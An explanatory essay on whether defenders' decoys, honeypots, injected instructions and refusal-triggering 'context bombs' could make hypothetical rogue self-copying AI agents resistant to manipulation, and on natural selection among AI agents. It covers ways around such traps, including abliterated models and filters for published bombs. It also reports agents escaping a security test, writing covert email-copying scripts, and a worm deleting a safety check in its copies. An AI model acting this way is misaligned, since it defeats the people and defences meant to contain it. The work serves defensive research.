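# Would attacks by defenders make rogue AI agents resistant to manipulation?

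## What would it mean for rogue AI agents to become resistant to manipulation?

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts and copies itself outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. The systems that worry security researchers run on large language models, which generate text and, with suitable software, can issue commands to a computer, search a network and write programs. Such an agent would need computing power and, with no legitimate owner to pay for it, would have to earn or steal it. The people whose machines it occupied would try to remove it. All the running copies and variants of such agents, whether or not they communicate, make up a population.

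Defenders can attack a population of rogue AI agents by patching software or closing servers. They can also manipulate the agents, which means changing their behavior through what they read. An agent finds its way around an unfamiliar network by reading files, web pages and error messages, so anyone who controls that material has some influence over what the agent does next. Resistance is a lasting property that makes an agent less likely to be manipulated. If defenders manipulate agents repeatedly, they might select for resistant agents or teach agents to resist.

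### No confirmed case so far

As of late November 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a lasting population of rogue AI agents. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) notes that AI systems have broken into other people's computers and out of the environments meant to hold them, but he calls full escape hypothetical, though perhaps nearby. His running example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an internal security test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, they ran code on dozens of its servers. This was a serious loss of control, but the agents did not establish themselves independently elsewhere. Nobody has shown that AI caused the computer outages that hit American airlines and banks in November. A cabinet secretary passed on a suspicion that "superintelligence"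 might be responsible, but the investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

The nearest real case of a rogue AI agent is one that criminals built and whose aims they chose. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec put a fake AI server on the internet, and the agent soon attacked it. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes an agent that searches for exposed AI systems, recruits them, and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency at the victims' expense. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec did not say how many victims the agent had compromised.

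An agent would need several abilities to manage without such backers. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025, identified four: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, copying itself onto new computers, and staying there. The models they tested succeeded at many of the components but posed no credible threat of self-replication. Zhou and Freeman, who work at the AI company Anthropic, argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that the gap is closing. They estimate that small models could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 and soon after spread across cheap household devices, doubling in number every few days.

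Their experiments did not come close to showing that. In a simplified network of eight emulated Android devices, deliberately left open, a very large model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole copying sequence on all eight in four of five trials. It installed a different, much smaller model, while GLM-5.2 itself stayed on an outside server because the devices could not hold it. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* that models able to do the copying are too big for the target devices, and that smaller models which fit cannot yet do it reliably. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said of the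 likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

The population of rogue AI agents is hypothetical, so any claim about how it would evolve is conditional, but the components exist and can be examined.

### What a copy inherits

An agent has three parts that can change, and they differ enormously in how much a change costs.

The weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. Given the same input and settings, exact copies behave alike except for random sampling, the element of chance in how a model picks its next word. A March 2026 essay, *personality self replicators*, estimates that a model of 500 billion parameters takes up about one terabyte, which would take more than nine days to upload over a slow home connection. Altering weights requires further training, which takes data and hardware. An agent can apparently direct some of that work. In the *persona self replication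 experiment*, researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to support an "awakened" persona taken from online communities, then had the persona oversee its own transfer to a fresh copy of GPT-4o and to a Llama model from Meta. The researchers report that the original had trouble telling the new versions from itself. However, people designed the exercise, and it preserved a personality in the new weights without testing resistance to manipulation.

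Whether copies of an agent inherit a change to its weights depends on where they get their weights. Zhou and Freeman describe an agent that either carries its weights along or downloads them from a public site. If it carries them, every descendant inherits the change, but if each descendant downloads the published version, the change is lost. An agent that sends its queries to a commercial AI provider has no weights of its own to alter. The provider can replace the model used by the whole population overnight, without knowing that the population exists.

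The harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. In OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular early in 2026, the files that distinguish one agent from another total roughly 50 kilobytes of plain text. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* shows how the software pastes such files into the model's prompt at each turn without compiling them. Editing the files therefore changes the agent almost at once. The agent reproduces by copying these files, so its copies inherit the change.

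Memory consists of the notes and logs an agent accumulates. It is the easiest part of an agent to change, because the agent changes it by working. It is also the easiest to lose, because a new copy has the notes only if someone or something passes them on, and anything the agent never wrote down disappears when it stops. *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, describes an Anthropic test of this kind of inheritance. Successive instances of a small model tried to install AI software on unfamiliar hardware, and each received its predecessor's notes on what had failed. The model succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has used a simpler definition in its tests, where a copy is a set of weights running on a server with an agent script, so a copy could reproduce without remembering anything.

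### Instructions, false facts and fixed scripts

Suppose an agent searching a company's network opens a text file that tells it to abandon its task. Placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction is called prompt injection. It works only if the agent mistakes data for a command.

The file might instead contain a password for a server that exists only to raise an alarm. The agent would then be led into a decoy by pursuing its own task rather than by obeying an instruction. A decoy is a fake machine, file or credential with no real use that a defender plants to attract and expose intruders. Fake machines like this are called honeypots, and decoys that mainly serve as alarms are often called canaries. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) trace honeypots back at least to the 1980s and give them two purposes, keeping attackers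 busy and learning their methods.

A context bomb is a short planted text meant to halt an attack by triggering the model's safety refusals. It fits neither description well, because the agent doesn't have to obey or believe the text. The text only has to resemble something the developer trained the model to refuse. Criminals already try to get around those refusals, but they do it to make the model carry out attacks, not to protect it from context bombs. The agent that Symantec caught and named Skynet came with layered prompts that presented credential theft as routine programming and told the model to disregard safety warnings.

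The difference between instructions and false facts is clearest with an attacker that cannot understand language. Bridges and colleagues sort attackers into scripted bots, agents running on language models, and humans. A scripted bot works through a fixed list of steps: connect to a machine, try a password, install a program if the password works. It does not interpret text, so telling it to stop has no effect. But a decoy that accepts the password meets the bot's condition for going ahead, so the bot continues. Many programmers have added checks for decoys, which the bot does not develop on its own. Bridges and colleagues cite a study that used 20 hand-written signatures to find over 19,000 such decoys, known as honeypots, on the internet.

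An agent could probably protect itself from text only up to a point. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a self-copying agent in a contained laboratory. It works out an attack for each machine it meets by reading what it finds there. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* contrasts this agent with a traditional worm, whose fixed list of attacks fails when a machine differs from what the worm's author expected. An agent that stopped interpreting text would be safe from injected instructions, but it would lose the ability to adapt its attacks to each machine.

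### Three routes to resistance, and 100 agents

Suppose 100 agents all come across the same decoy, a planted password. It catches 95, which the defenders shut down, and 5 escape. Each survivor makes 20 copies, so there are 100 agents again. These meet the same decoy, and this time 40 escape.

Luck does not explain that result. If every agent had the same 5 per cent chance of escaping in both rounds, 10 or more escapes in the second round would happen about 3 times in 100, and 40 would almost never happen. The defenders should also check that nobody broke the decoy between rounds. If nobody did, three explanations remain.

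Selection is a change in a population because some heritable variants survive or copy themselves more than others. Suppose that 8 of the original 100 agents had a line in their harness that made them ignore half the passwords they found, perhaps to save computing time. Four of those 8 escape the decoy, along with 1 of the 92 ordinary agents. After the survivors are copied, 80 agents have the line and 20 don't, and half of the 80 escape the next decoy, which gives the 40. The mix of agents has changed, though no individual agent has improved. Biologists would say the variant has higher fitness, which is the expected number of surviving copies a variant leaves in a given environment. Here it is 10 for agents with the line and about 0.2 for the rest. On a network with no decoys, the same line would only make an agent miss real openings. That loss is its fitness cost, meaning what a resistant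 variant loses where the threat it resists is absent.

An agent learns when information it receives changes it or what it passes on. Here the 100 agents can start out identical, and the 5 survivors can survive by luck. One survivor might record that the agents that used a certain password went silent. If the survivors share that note and their copies inherit it, the copies do better. The information might even come from an agent that the decoy caught, if it sent a message before the defenders stopped it.

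Deliberate redesign is a change made on purpose by a human operator, an AI developer or the agent itself. A criminal who sees 95 agents disappear may rewrite the harness within days. A developer's change need not be a response to a trap. For example, AI companies train their models to resist prompt injection to protect ordinary customers, and a rogue agent running on such a model would be protected too. This training does not always have the results the company intended. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports OpenAI's November 2026 disclosure that an agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email but never ran them. OpenAI thought this behaviour "might be rooted in" its training against prompt injection, but was not certain.

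All three accounts end with 40 escapes, so the count alone cannot tell them apart. Other evidence could:

| Evidence | Selection | Learning | Deliberate redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the useful trait appears | Before the first decoy, in a few agents | After contact with the decoy, or news of it | With a new version that has a date |
| Which agents improve | Descendants of the variant | Any agent that has the information, related or not | Every agent on the new version, even those that never met a decoy |
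| Testing one agent twice | Same chance both times | Better once the information arrives | Better once the new version arrives |
| Erasing the agents' notes | No effect, unless the variant sits in the notes | Escapes fall back towards 5 in 100 | No effect, unless the new version sits in the notes |
| A decoy that records agents but lets them go on copying | No improvement | Improvement still possible | Improvement still possible |

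In real cases, these processes would mix. A note that begins as learning becomes a heritable variant once copies carry it, and selection can then spread it. An agent that works out what happened and rewrites its own harness has both learned and redesigned itself. The essay on personality self-replicators predicts such mixtures. It describes mutation as edits to an agent's files and, to some extent, its logs, with selection among the results, and it also describes agents that solve the problems in front of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the vocabulary more loosely. It lists "selection pressures" among seven risk factors for groups of AI agents, but includes the effects of training and the choices of the people who deploy the agents, much of which is deliberate redesign in the sense above. The distinction matters to a defender because withholding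 information from the agents would hamper learning but do nothing against selection.

### Three things that go by the name of resistance

One way an agent can resist manipulation is to ignore instructions that it finds in data, which is what developers usually mean when they say that a model resists prompt injection. This does not protect the agent against a planted password, because it can keep to its own task and still believe that the password is real.

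Recognising decoys requires a different ability, that of judging whether a machine or file is what it appears to be. The closest precedent is anti-analysis, the features that ordinary malware uses to detect or frustrate the tools used to study it. Either sort of resistance may be narrow, covering only known tricks, or general, covering new ones as well. Our survivor's note about one password is an extremely narrow form of resistance. A fair test of general resistance is an adaptive attack, in which the defender designs the attack with knowledge of the agent's particular defence.

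An agent may also limit the damage after something has fooled it. Strictly speaking this is not resistance, since the agent falls for the trap as often as before. The laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built limits damage well because it runs its model on many of the machines it has taken over, so removing any one of them does not stop it. Skynet was much worse at this. The agent gave Symantec's honeypot its entire set of instructions, and that one mistake exposed the campaign's methods. Selection could favour damage limitation as strongly as it favours spotting the trap, because a variant that loses one copy to each decoy leaves more descendants than a variant that loses fifty. A defender who counted only the survivors could easily conclude that the agents had become harder to fool when they had only become better at limiting the damage.

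## How well do traps and injected instructions work against AI attackers now?

Researchers have tested traps on AI attackers since 2024, and in most tests the traps worked against most of the attackers. The researchers ran the agents themselves, against practice targets, and told them to break in rather than to copy themselves. A trap's high success rate in these tests therefore shows that it can keep an agent from its target. The number of copies a rogue agent would lose as a result depends on what the defender does next, which most of the tests left out.

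### Giving the intruder instructions

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) described Mantis, an early defence that answers an AI attacker with injected instructions. Mantis runs fake services alongside a machine's real ones, such as a file server that lets anyone log in. Legitimate users have no reason to break into a fake service, so Mantis treats any visitor who does as hostile and adds an instruction to its reply, in a form that a person at a screen would not see. It waits for the break-in partly because the researchers found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. They also found that an instruction worked better when it seemed to help with the attack than when it bluntly told the agent to ignore its earlier orders.

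In the milder version, the instruction sends the agent into a tarpit, a fake file system with endless folders. Pasquini and colleagues saw no agent leave once it was inside. The agents kept opening folders in search of a file that did not exist, and longer folder listings increased the attacker's bill because AI companies charge by the amount of text a model reads. The aggressive version tricks the agent into running a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer, which raises legal and ethical problems.

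The attacker in these tests was PentestGPT, a tool for penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses). The team adapted it to work without a human and ran it on two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Across three practice machines, it gained control of its target in 58 of 60 runs with no defence and in 15 of 240 with Mantis. A run counted as a win for Mantis only if its tarpit or takeover also worked. Pasquini and colleagues report a success rate of about 95 per cent, though the runs in their results table come to 224 of 240, or 93 per cent.

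The company that supplies the practice machines rates all three "very easy". Pasquini and colleagues chose them because PentestGPT rarely managed anything harder. They argue that easy machines are a hard test of the defence, because the agent may find a real way in instead of pursuing the decoy. The failures partly support this: when an agent botched its attack on a fake login page, it sometimes moved on to the real service. Even so, the 93 per cent figure comes from one attack tool and two models that are now old, tested on machines meant for beginners.

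### Giving the intruder false facts

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) relies much less on instructions. Only one of the 15 techniques in its toolkit, CHeaT, needs prompt injection. Eleven use misinformation, such as false reports that a system has no weaknesses, wrong version numbers for its software, and trails of tempting file names. In one experiment, PentestGPT found a promising folder with 250 more nested inside it, and over 20 trials it consistently went to the bottom.

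They first tested 4,233 pieces of planted data, one at a time, on three attack tools running on four models. The average success rate was between 55 and 68 per cent, depending on the model. The standard for success was fairly low, because a false fact generally counted once it had entered the agent's running notes, whether or not the attack then failed. The models also had different weaknesses. Tricks that led an agent to run untrusted code worked 75 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided the code 44 per cent of the time.

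Using several traps can also raise the chance that an agent falls for at least one. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculated, but did not observe, that even the most resistant model would fall for at least one of five randomly chosen traps more than 95 per cent of the time. This estimate is too high if an agent that sees through one trap is more likely to see through the next.

When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues reworded their traps as injected instructions, a few became more effective but most became less so, often because the model or the company serving it detected the manipulation attempt. The researchers expect false facts to remain effective for longer, because an agent has few ways to check whether what it reads is true.

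They then planted ten pieces of data on each of 11 practice machines. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked every machine three times with the traps and three times without. With the traps, it never identified a way in, which is why Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' summary of the work gives the traps a 100 per cent success rate. But on six of the machines, including both hard ones, PentestGPT had failed at least one necessary stage in all three runs without traps. The traps therefore prevented a full takeover only on the other five.

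### Context bombs

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a working paper from July, used much stronger attackers. Tracebit sells decoys to companies and now offers context bombs as an optional extra, so it has a commercial interest in the results. It built a mock company account on Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, with about 300 resources such as databases and stored passwords. Deliberate set-up mistakes left ten routes of attack open. Each agent started with a low-level login and instructions to explore everything, achieve the greatest impact it could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible.

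Tracebit scored 152 runs across five models, some in a clean account and the others in an identical account with one decoy added, a stored secret whose content was a context bomb. Agents gained full administrator access in 57 per cent of the clean runs and 5 per cent of the runs with a bomb. Full compromise, meaning administrator access plus a lasting way back in, fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent. Agents completed at least one of the ten attacks in 91 per cent of the clean runs and 15 per cent of the runs with a bomb. The attacks they still completed were mostly minor, because the serious ones required enough exploring to find the bomb. In the runs with a bomb, every agent that completed an attack also set off the decoy's alarm.

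Tracebit highlighted different measures for different models, so the rows below are not strictly comparable.

| Model and developer | Measure | Clean account | With context bomb | Subject of the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Administrator access | 93% | 0% | Dangerous biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Any attack completed | 90% | 0% | Dangerous biology |
| GLM 5.2 (Zhipu AI) | Administrator access | 64% | 6% | Chinese politics |
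| DeepSeek 4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Any attack completed | 100% | 13% | Chinese politics |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | Any attack completed | 80% | 22% | Chinese politics |

The share of runs in which Gemini achieved full compromise, the most serious measure, also fell from 60 per cent without a context bomb to zero with one, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026).

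The subject has to match the model because refusals depend on what a particular company wants its model to avoid. A developer can train the model to decline a subject, and the company that serves the model can run a separate filter that cuts the exchange off. Tracebit found that politically sensitive text stopped Chinese models when Chinese providers served them. Its illustration of a DeepSeek run ends with an error message about risky content, which looks like it came from a provider's filter. If so, the same model might continue when run on a stolen server without that filter.

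Once an agent refuses, it tends to keep refusing. In The Indian Express' *What is context bombing*, Tracebit's chief executive, Andy Smith, says of the agents: "Once they get that into their context they are going to keep refusing". The context is the text the model is processing, so this applies to a single run. A new copy of the agent would start with a clean context and would have to find the bomb too before it was stopped.

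Few texts are strong enough to do this. By the time an agent reaches the decoy, it has usually read tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) of other material, and Tracebit found that strings that trigger a refusal on their own mostly fail in the middle of an attack. It screened many candidates on a smaller practice system, discarded most of them and took the best to the full test. The averages therefore describe strings already selected for working well, and a defender who did not know which model was attacking could expect weaker results. The samples were also small. If the 152 runs were spread evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition, and zero successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 per cent.

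Ayzenshteyn and colleagues included the defensive use of such text among their 15 techniques a year before Tracebit, which believed it was the first to use it this way. They tested the idea on older models and did not name it.

### Attackers without guardrails

Schneier (2026) accepted in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that context bombs seem to work, but only against agents with guardrails, the restrictions that developers place on what a model will do. He expects more attackers to run models without guardrails on their own machines. Anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its refusals, and researchers call models altered this way "abliterated". Tracebit had not tested any abliterated models by July, so it could not say how well they attack or whether context bombs affect them.

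This objection is more serious for rogue AI agents than for most present-day criminals. If an agent sends its queries to a commercial provider, the provider can close its account. An agent that runs its own copy of the weights is more likely to last because it needs no such account, and someone may also have removed its model's refusals. So context bombs could work best on the agents that are easiest to stop by other means.

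But Schneier's objection applies only to traps that work by making the model refuse. A planted password can still fool a model that refuses nothing. One reader of his blog suggested that such a model might even be easier to steer with injected instructions, because it would be less likely to refuse them.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) provides better evidence on traps that do not need a refusal. The company excluded every run that ended in a refusal or a block by the provider, whereas in July it had counted refusals as successes for the defence. It tested nine kinds of deception, including false documents, dead ends and time-wasting recovery tasks, on seven models in 773 runs. (Tracebit calls all nine "context bombs", using the term for much more than text that triggers refusals.) Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs when the account contained only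 ordinary decoys, and in 13 of 70 when all nine deceptions were added.

Townsend (2026) reported in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that context bombs cut attack success by up to 91 per cent. That figure is the fall in the average number of objectives achieved per run, from 2.48 to 0.23. The share of runs with any success fell from 99 to 19 per cent.

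A combination of deceptions cut successful attacks by Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber from 39 in 40 runs to none. One of these deceptions, a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys, cut successes to 2 in 40 on its own. Some agents accepted the report and stopped early, leaving alone systems they could have broken into. The trick relies on agents avoiding decoys, so an agent that grew warier, but no better at telling real machines from fake ones, might become easier to manipulate this way.

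OpenAI's Astra was much harder to stop. It reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with all nine deceptions in place, compared with 3 of 10 for Opus and 2 of 10 for GLM. The deceptions still hindered it. An average run took 81 minutes instead of 9, the cost rose from $5.55 to $21.77, and completed objectives fell from 2.4 to 1.1 per run. Tracebit says it has generally found more capable models harder to deceive.

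In July, by contrast, the strongest attackers were stopped most completely. The two results are compatible if a context bomb mainly tests how strictly a developer has trained its model to refuse, while the October deceptions test how well a model judges what it finds. Ten runs per model is too few to be sure. If this explanation is right, traps made of false facts would work less well as AI improves, even if no rogue agent learned from them. The October results do not settle Schneier's objection, because none of the seven models that Tracebit lists is abliterated.

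Slowing an attacker down is useful only if someone responds to the alarm. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes an earlier Tracebit test of ten models. The top models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and ordinary decoys gave the defender a head start of about eight minutes. In the October study, 41 of the 71 agents facing ordinary decoys had reached an objective after five minutes, compared with none of the 70 facing all nine deceptions. OpenAI has drawn a similar lesson from its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. At the Black Hat security conference, it recommended planting fake credentials because "Uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker" (quoted by Tracebit).

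### What decoys add to repairs

The practice targets in these experiments had real weaknesses that the defenders left open. Outside a laboratory, a defender would normally repair known weaknesses. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) studied how much decoys contribute after those repairs. The decoys were ordinary fake files and credentials, with no injected instructions.

In a first trial, the system leaked a genuine access key, and Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere. A small model (9.7 billion parameters) ignored every decoy, found the real key and exported the protected records in six requests. It did the same in a second session with more elaborate decoys. Two sessions prove little, but they show how a decoy can fail even when the agent doesn't recognise it, because an agent that already has a way in has no need to look at anything else.

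For the main study, Ghifiardi moved the fake key to where the real one had been and set the system to cut off any client that used it. An even smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, attacked three versions of the system 20 times each. It exported the records in all 20 runs when the leak was open and in none when the leak was closed, with or without the fake key. Using the fake key got the attacker cut off in 19 of the 20 runs that included it. Ghifiardi concludes that closing the leak prevented the exports and that the fake key served to detect the attacker.

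The result is sound, but the experiment could not have shown any further benefit from the decoy because the repair had already reduced the attacker's successes to zero. It also involved one known weakness and a model that had been told where to look for it. Decoys might help far more when the defender does not know what is broken, which is the situation Pasquini and colleagues designed Mantis for.

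*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to that situation, because it had a language model read each application's source code and plan decoys to suit it. Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without the decoys and in 5 of 40 with them. ARTEX, an attack framework that intruders have used in real break-ins, was tested on two sets of tasks. In the first, it compromised the real application in 20 of 40 tasks without decoys and in none with them, although only 31 of the runs with decoys were valid. In the second, its successes fell from 15 of 20 to none.

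ARTEX also reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five runs, it labelled one planted item as a decoy but still reported another as real, so spotting one decoy is weak evidence of resistance.

Ghifiardi's remaining trials tested what happens after detection. On a cloud server, a honeypot's alarm led the system to refuse the attacker's valid login within about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. In a trial with five AI attackers at once, three used the fake key and lost their access 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it, while the other two kept theirs. Losing access to one system harms a rogue agent much less than being shut down, and a population of agents could survive a great many such losses.

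The decoys also caught a legitimate AI agent. It had the correct key in its instructions, but it chose a fake one it came across and lost its access. Defenders who use honeypots have always assumed that only intruders touch them. Ghifiardi argues that where legitimate AI agents share the system, defenders should treat touching a decoy as strong evidence of an intrusion but not proof, and should make their response easy to reverse.

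### First encounters

Nearly all of these attackers were meeting the traps for the first time. Tracebit's July agents had no warning of deception, and Ghifiardi started each session of his main study with a new conversation. None of the experiments let an agent fail, keep notes and come back to the same network. The success rates therefore come mostly from first encounters, when traps should work best. There are some hints of how knowing about traps might change the results. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested attackers that knew about their traps, and Cox mentions that agents warned of possible deception did less damage.

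Attackers will soon learn about these defenses. Pasquini and colleagues released Mantis as open-source software, as Ayzenshteyn and colleagues did with CHeaT, and Tracebit has put its original context bombs online. Tracebit expects its research to enter the training data of new models before long, which would change the models that rogue agents run on even if the agents did nothing. A commenter on Schneier's blog predicted that the defenses would stop working sooner than that, because attackers would notice that their agents had stopped, read the logs and add a filter.

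A filter would block the published texts, but the underlying weakness is harder to remove. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025, according to Help Net Security, that developers may never fully fix prompt injection because language models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions. Pasquini and colleagues concede that attackers who know about Mantis can tell their agents to avoid its decoys, but they expect that attackers will often need a person to supervise the agent. A criminal gang could provide a supervisor and accept a slower attack, but rogue AI agents with no human backers would have no one to do this.

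## Could natural selection act on a population of AI agents?

A population of rogue AI agents could become harder to fool even if nobody repairs it, as long as the agents that fall for traps differ from those that don't and their offspring inherit the difference. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, and *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, applies them to AI. Individuals must vary. The variants must differ in fitness, so that some survive and reproduce more than others in a given environment. The traits that cause those differences must be heritable, so that offspring share them with their parents. The conditions don't require genes or living things, so software can meet them too.

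A population of exact copies does not meet the conditions for natural selection, because it has no variation. If every agent has the same 5 per cent chance of escaping a decoy, the few that escape do so by luck. Their copies have the same 5 per cent chance, so a defender could use the decoy a hundred times without making the agents any harder to fool. Boudry and Friederich similarly write that some computer viruses spread more than others, but most have no source of mutations.

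Living things get new variants partly from mistakes in copying their DNA. Computers make very few copying mistakes and can check a file after copying it, so a terabyte of weights normally arrives unchanged. Variation among AI agents would have to come mostly from other sources.

If agents run different models, their weights vary, and selection would have plenty of variation to act on, provided that agents copy their weights to each machine they take over. If each agent instead uses whatever model is already installed on the machine, the offspring of a resistant agent will be no more resistant than average.

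An edited prompt is a better candidate for selection, because a copy usually receives the whole prompt. Agents' memories vary even more than their prompts, but the notes in them may not last. The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built compresses its older observations to make room for new ones. A few rounds of compression could erase a warning about a decoy, and selection has little effect on a trait that lineages lose so quickly.

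### What varied in the adaptive worm

The worm is the closest thing to a test case, because it copied itself for several generations. Guan and colleagues ran it 15 times, each time releasing one agent into a network of 33 virtual machines, where it worked unaided for seven days. On average it took full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies on 20.4. The longest chain of copying in a run averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached a seventh generation.

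Every copy used the same open-weight model, which the researchers had not altered, so there were no differences in the weights for selection to act on. Copies with identical inherited traits still had very different results. Only 44 per cent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and when one copy failed, another would often succeed later because random sampling had led the model to a different plan. An agent's position in the network could also matter, since a copy surrounded by easy targets can leave more offspring than an identical copy surrounded by hard ones.

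Each new copy did inherit its parent's code and its parent's information about which targets remained. But when an agent found a password, it sent it to a store that all the copies could use, whether or not they were related. Biologists call this horizontal transmission. Boudry and Friederich point out that natural selection is much weaker when useful traits spread this way, because the individual that has the trait gains no lasting advantage over the others. A population of worms that shared warnings about decoys could become harder to fool very quickly, but differences between lineages would contribute little to the change.

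A few copies also acquired changes that their relatives lacked. Guan and colleagues had given the worm a list of machines to leave alone, and some agents removed a machine from the list before attacking it. In early experiments, a safety check mistakenly stopped new copies from starting on certain operating systems. Several times, without being told to, the parent found the check, deleted it from the copy's code and started the copy again.

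An edit like that meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Some copies had it and others didn't, it allowed reproduction on machines where the original code failed, and the new copy carried it in the files it would use to make its own offspring. The agent redesigned its code deliberately, in response to a particular failure, but selection could then have spread the edit. The main results measure how far the worm travelled, not whether edited lineages outgrew unedited ones, and five generations with about 20 copies gave edited lineages little chance to do so.

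One run, which Guan and colleagues excluded from their results, shows another way a population can change. The researchers had accidentally included a file of administrator passwords with the worm's code. The agents found the passwords, shared them and spread unusually fast. After 80 hours the researchers shut the agents down by hand but missed one that still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again from that agent.

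The survivor escaped because the researchers overlooked it, not because it was unusually good at hiding, and its traits became common among its descendants. Biologists call this a founder effect. If a defender wipes out almost a whole population and later finds an odd trait in all the agents that replace it, the defender can't conclude that the trait helped the survivor escape.

The experiments did not test whether traps select for resistance. The network had no active defences, and every machine had at least one weakness that the worm could exploit. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes judging whether an AI system can "become a lineage" by checking for five properties: making new copies, passing on lasting traits, producing variants, facing pressures that favour some variants, and having access to an environment such as a cloud service. The worm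 had four of these properties. It copied itself, passed on code and information, occasionally rewrote that code, and had a network to work in. Traps would have added the remaining one, pressure that favours some variants.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Researchers disagree about whether AI is already subject to natural selection, but most of the debate concerns commercial products. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition among companies and armed forces would favour AI agents that deceive people and seek power. For example, he compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will tend to outperform the first, and competitors will copy it even if nobody wants this result. Hendrycks adds that the pace of evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years,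 and that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think this proves little because dog breeding meets them too. The outcome of selection depends on who selects and what they want. Many dog breeds, for example, are docile because breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from reproducing.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit small undirected changes, and the environment, rather than anyone's choice, determines which changes spread. Engineers, by contrast, make large changes on purpose, borrow features from competitors and decide what to keep. The more intelligence directs the process, Boudry and Friederich argue, the less reason there is to expect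 the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce. They call AI under human control "domesticated", but domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since the term would cover a weapon that its makers selected for lethality.

Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AI that "goes feral" by copying itself without human supervision. Even then, they suggest, capable systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This would make the process less Darwinian, but it would not necessarily slow the appearance of resistance, because an agent that works out how a trap operates can rewrite its harness without waiting for a useful variant to arise by chance. Planning would not end selection either. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that Lewontin's conditions still hold when variation comes from a guided search. If an agent produced three redesigned versions of itself,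 for example, the defenders' traps would still affect which of them left copies.

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper in *PNAS* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, draws a similar distinction. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could also inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The worm's shared passwords are a modest example of inheriting acquired traits, and its edited code is a modest example of improvement by design.

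Boudry replied in the same journal in July that the three had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the case at greater length. Part of the dispute is about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Müller and colleagues thought it was edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry answers that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring. He likewise compares openly published models, which thousands of users copy and modify, to medieval crops, which also had thousands of human breeders. He counts criminals who modify a model to get past filters as breeders too, though with bad intentions.

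Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so even careful breeding could miss a rare and catastrophic failure. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into other machines. In their view, this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution, but it could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

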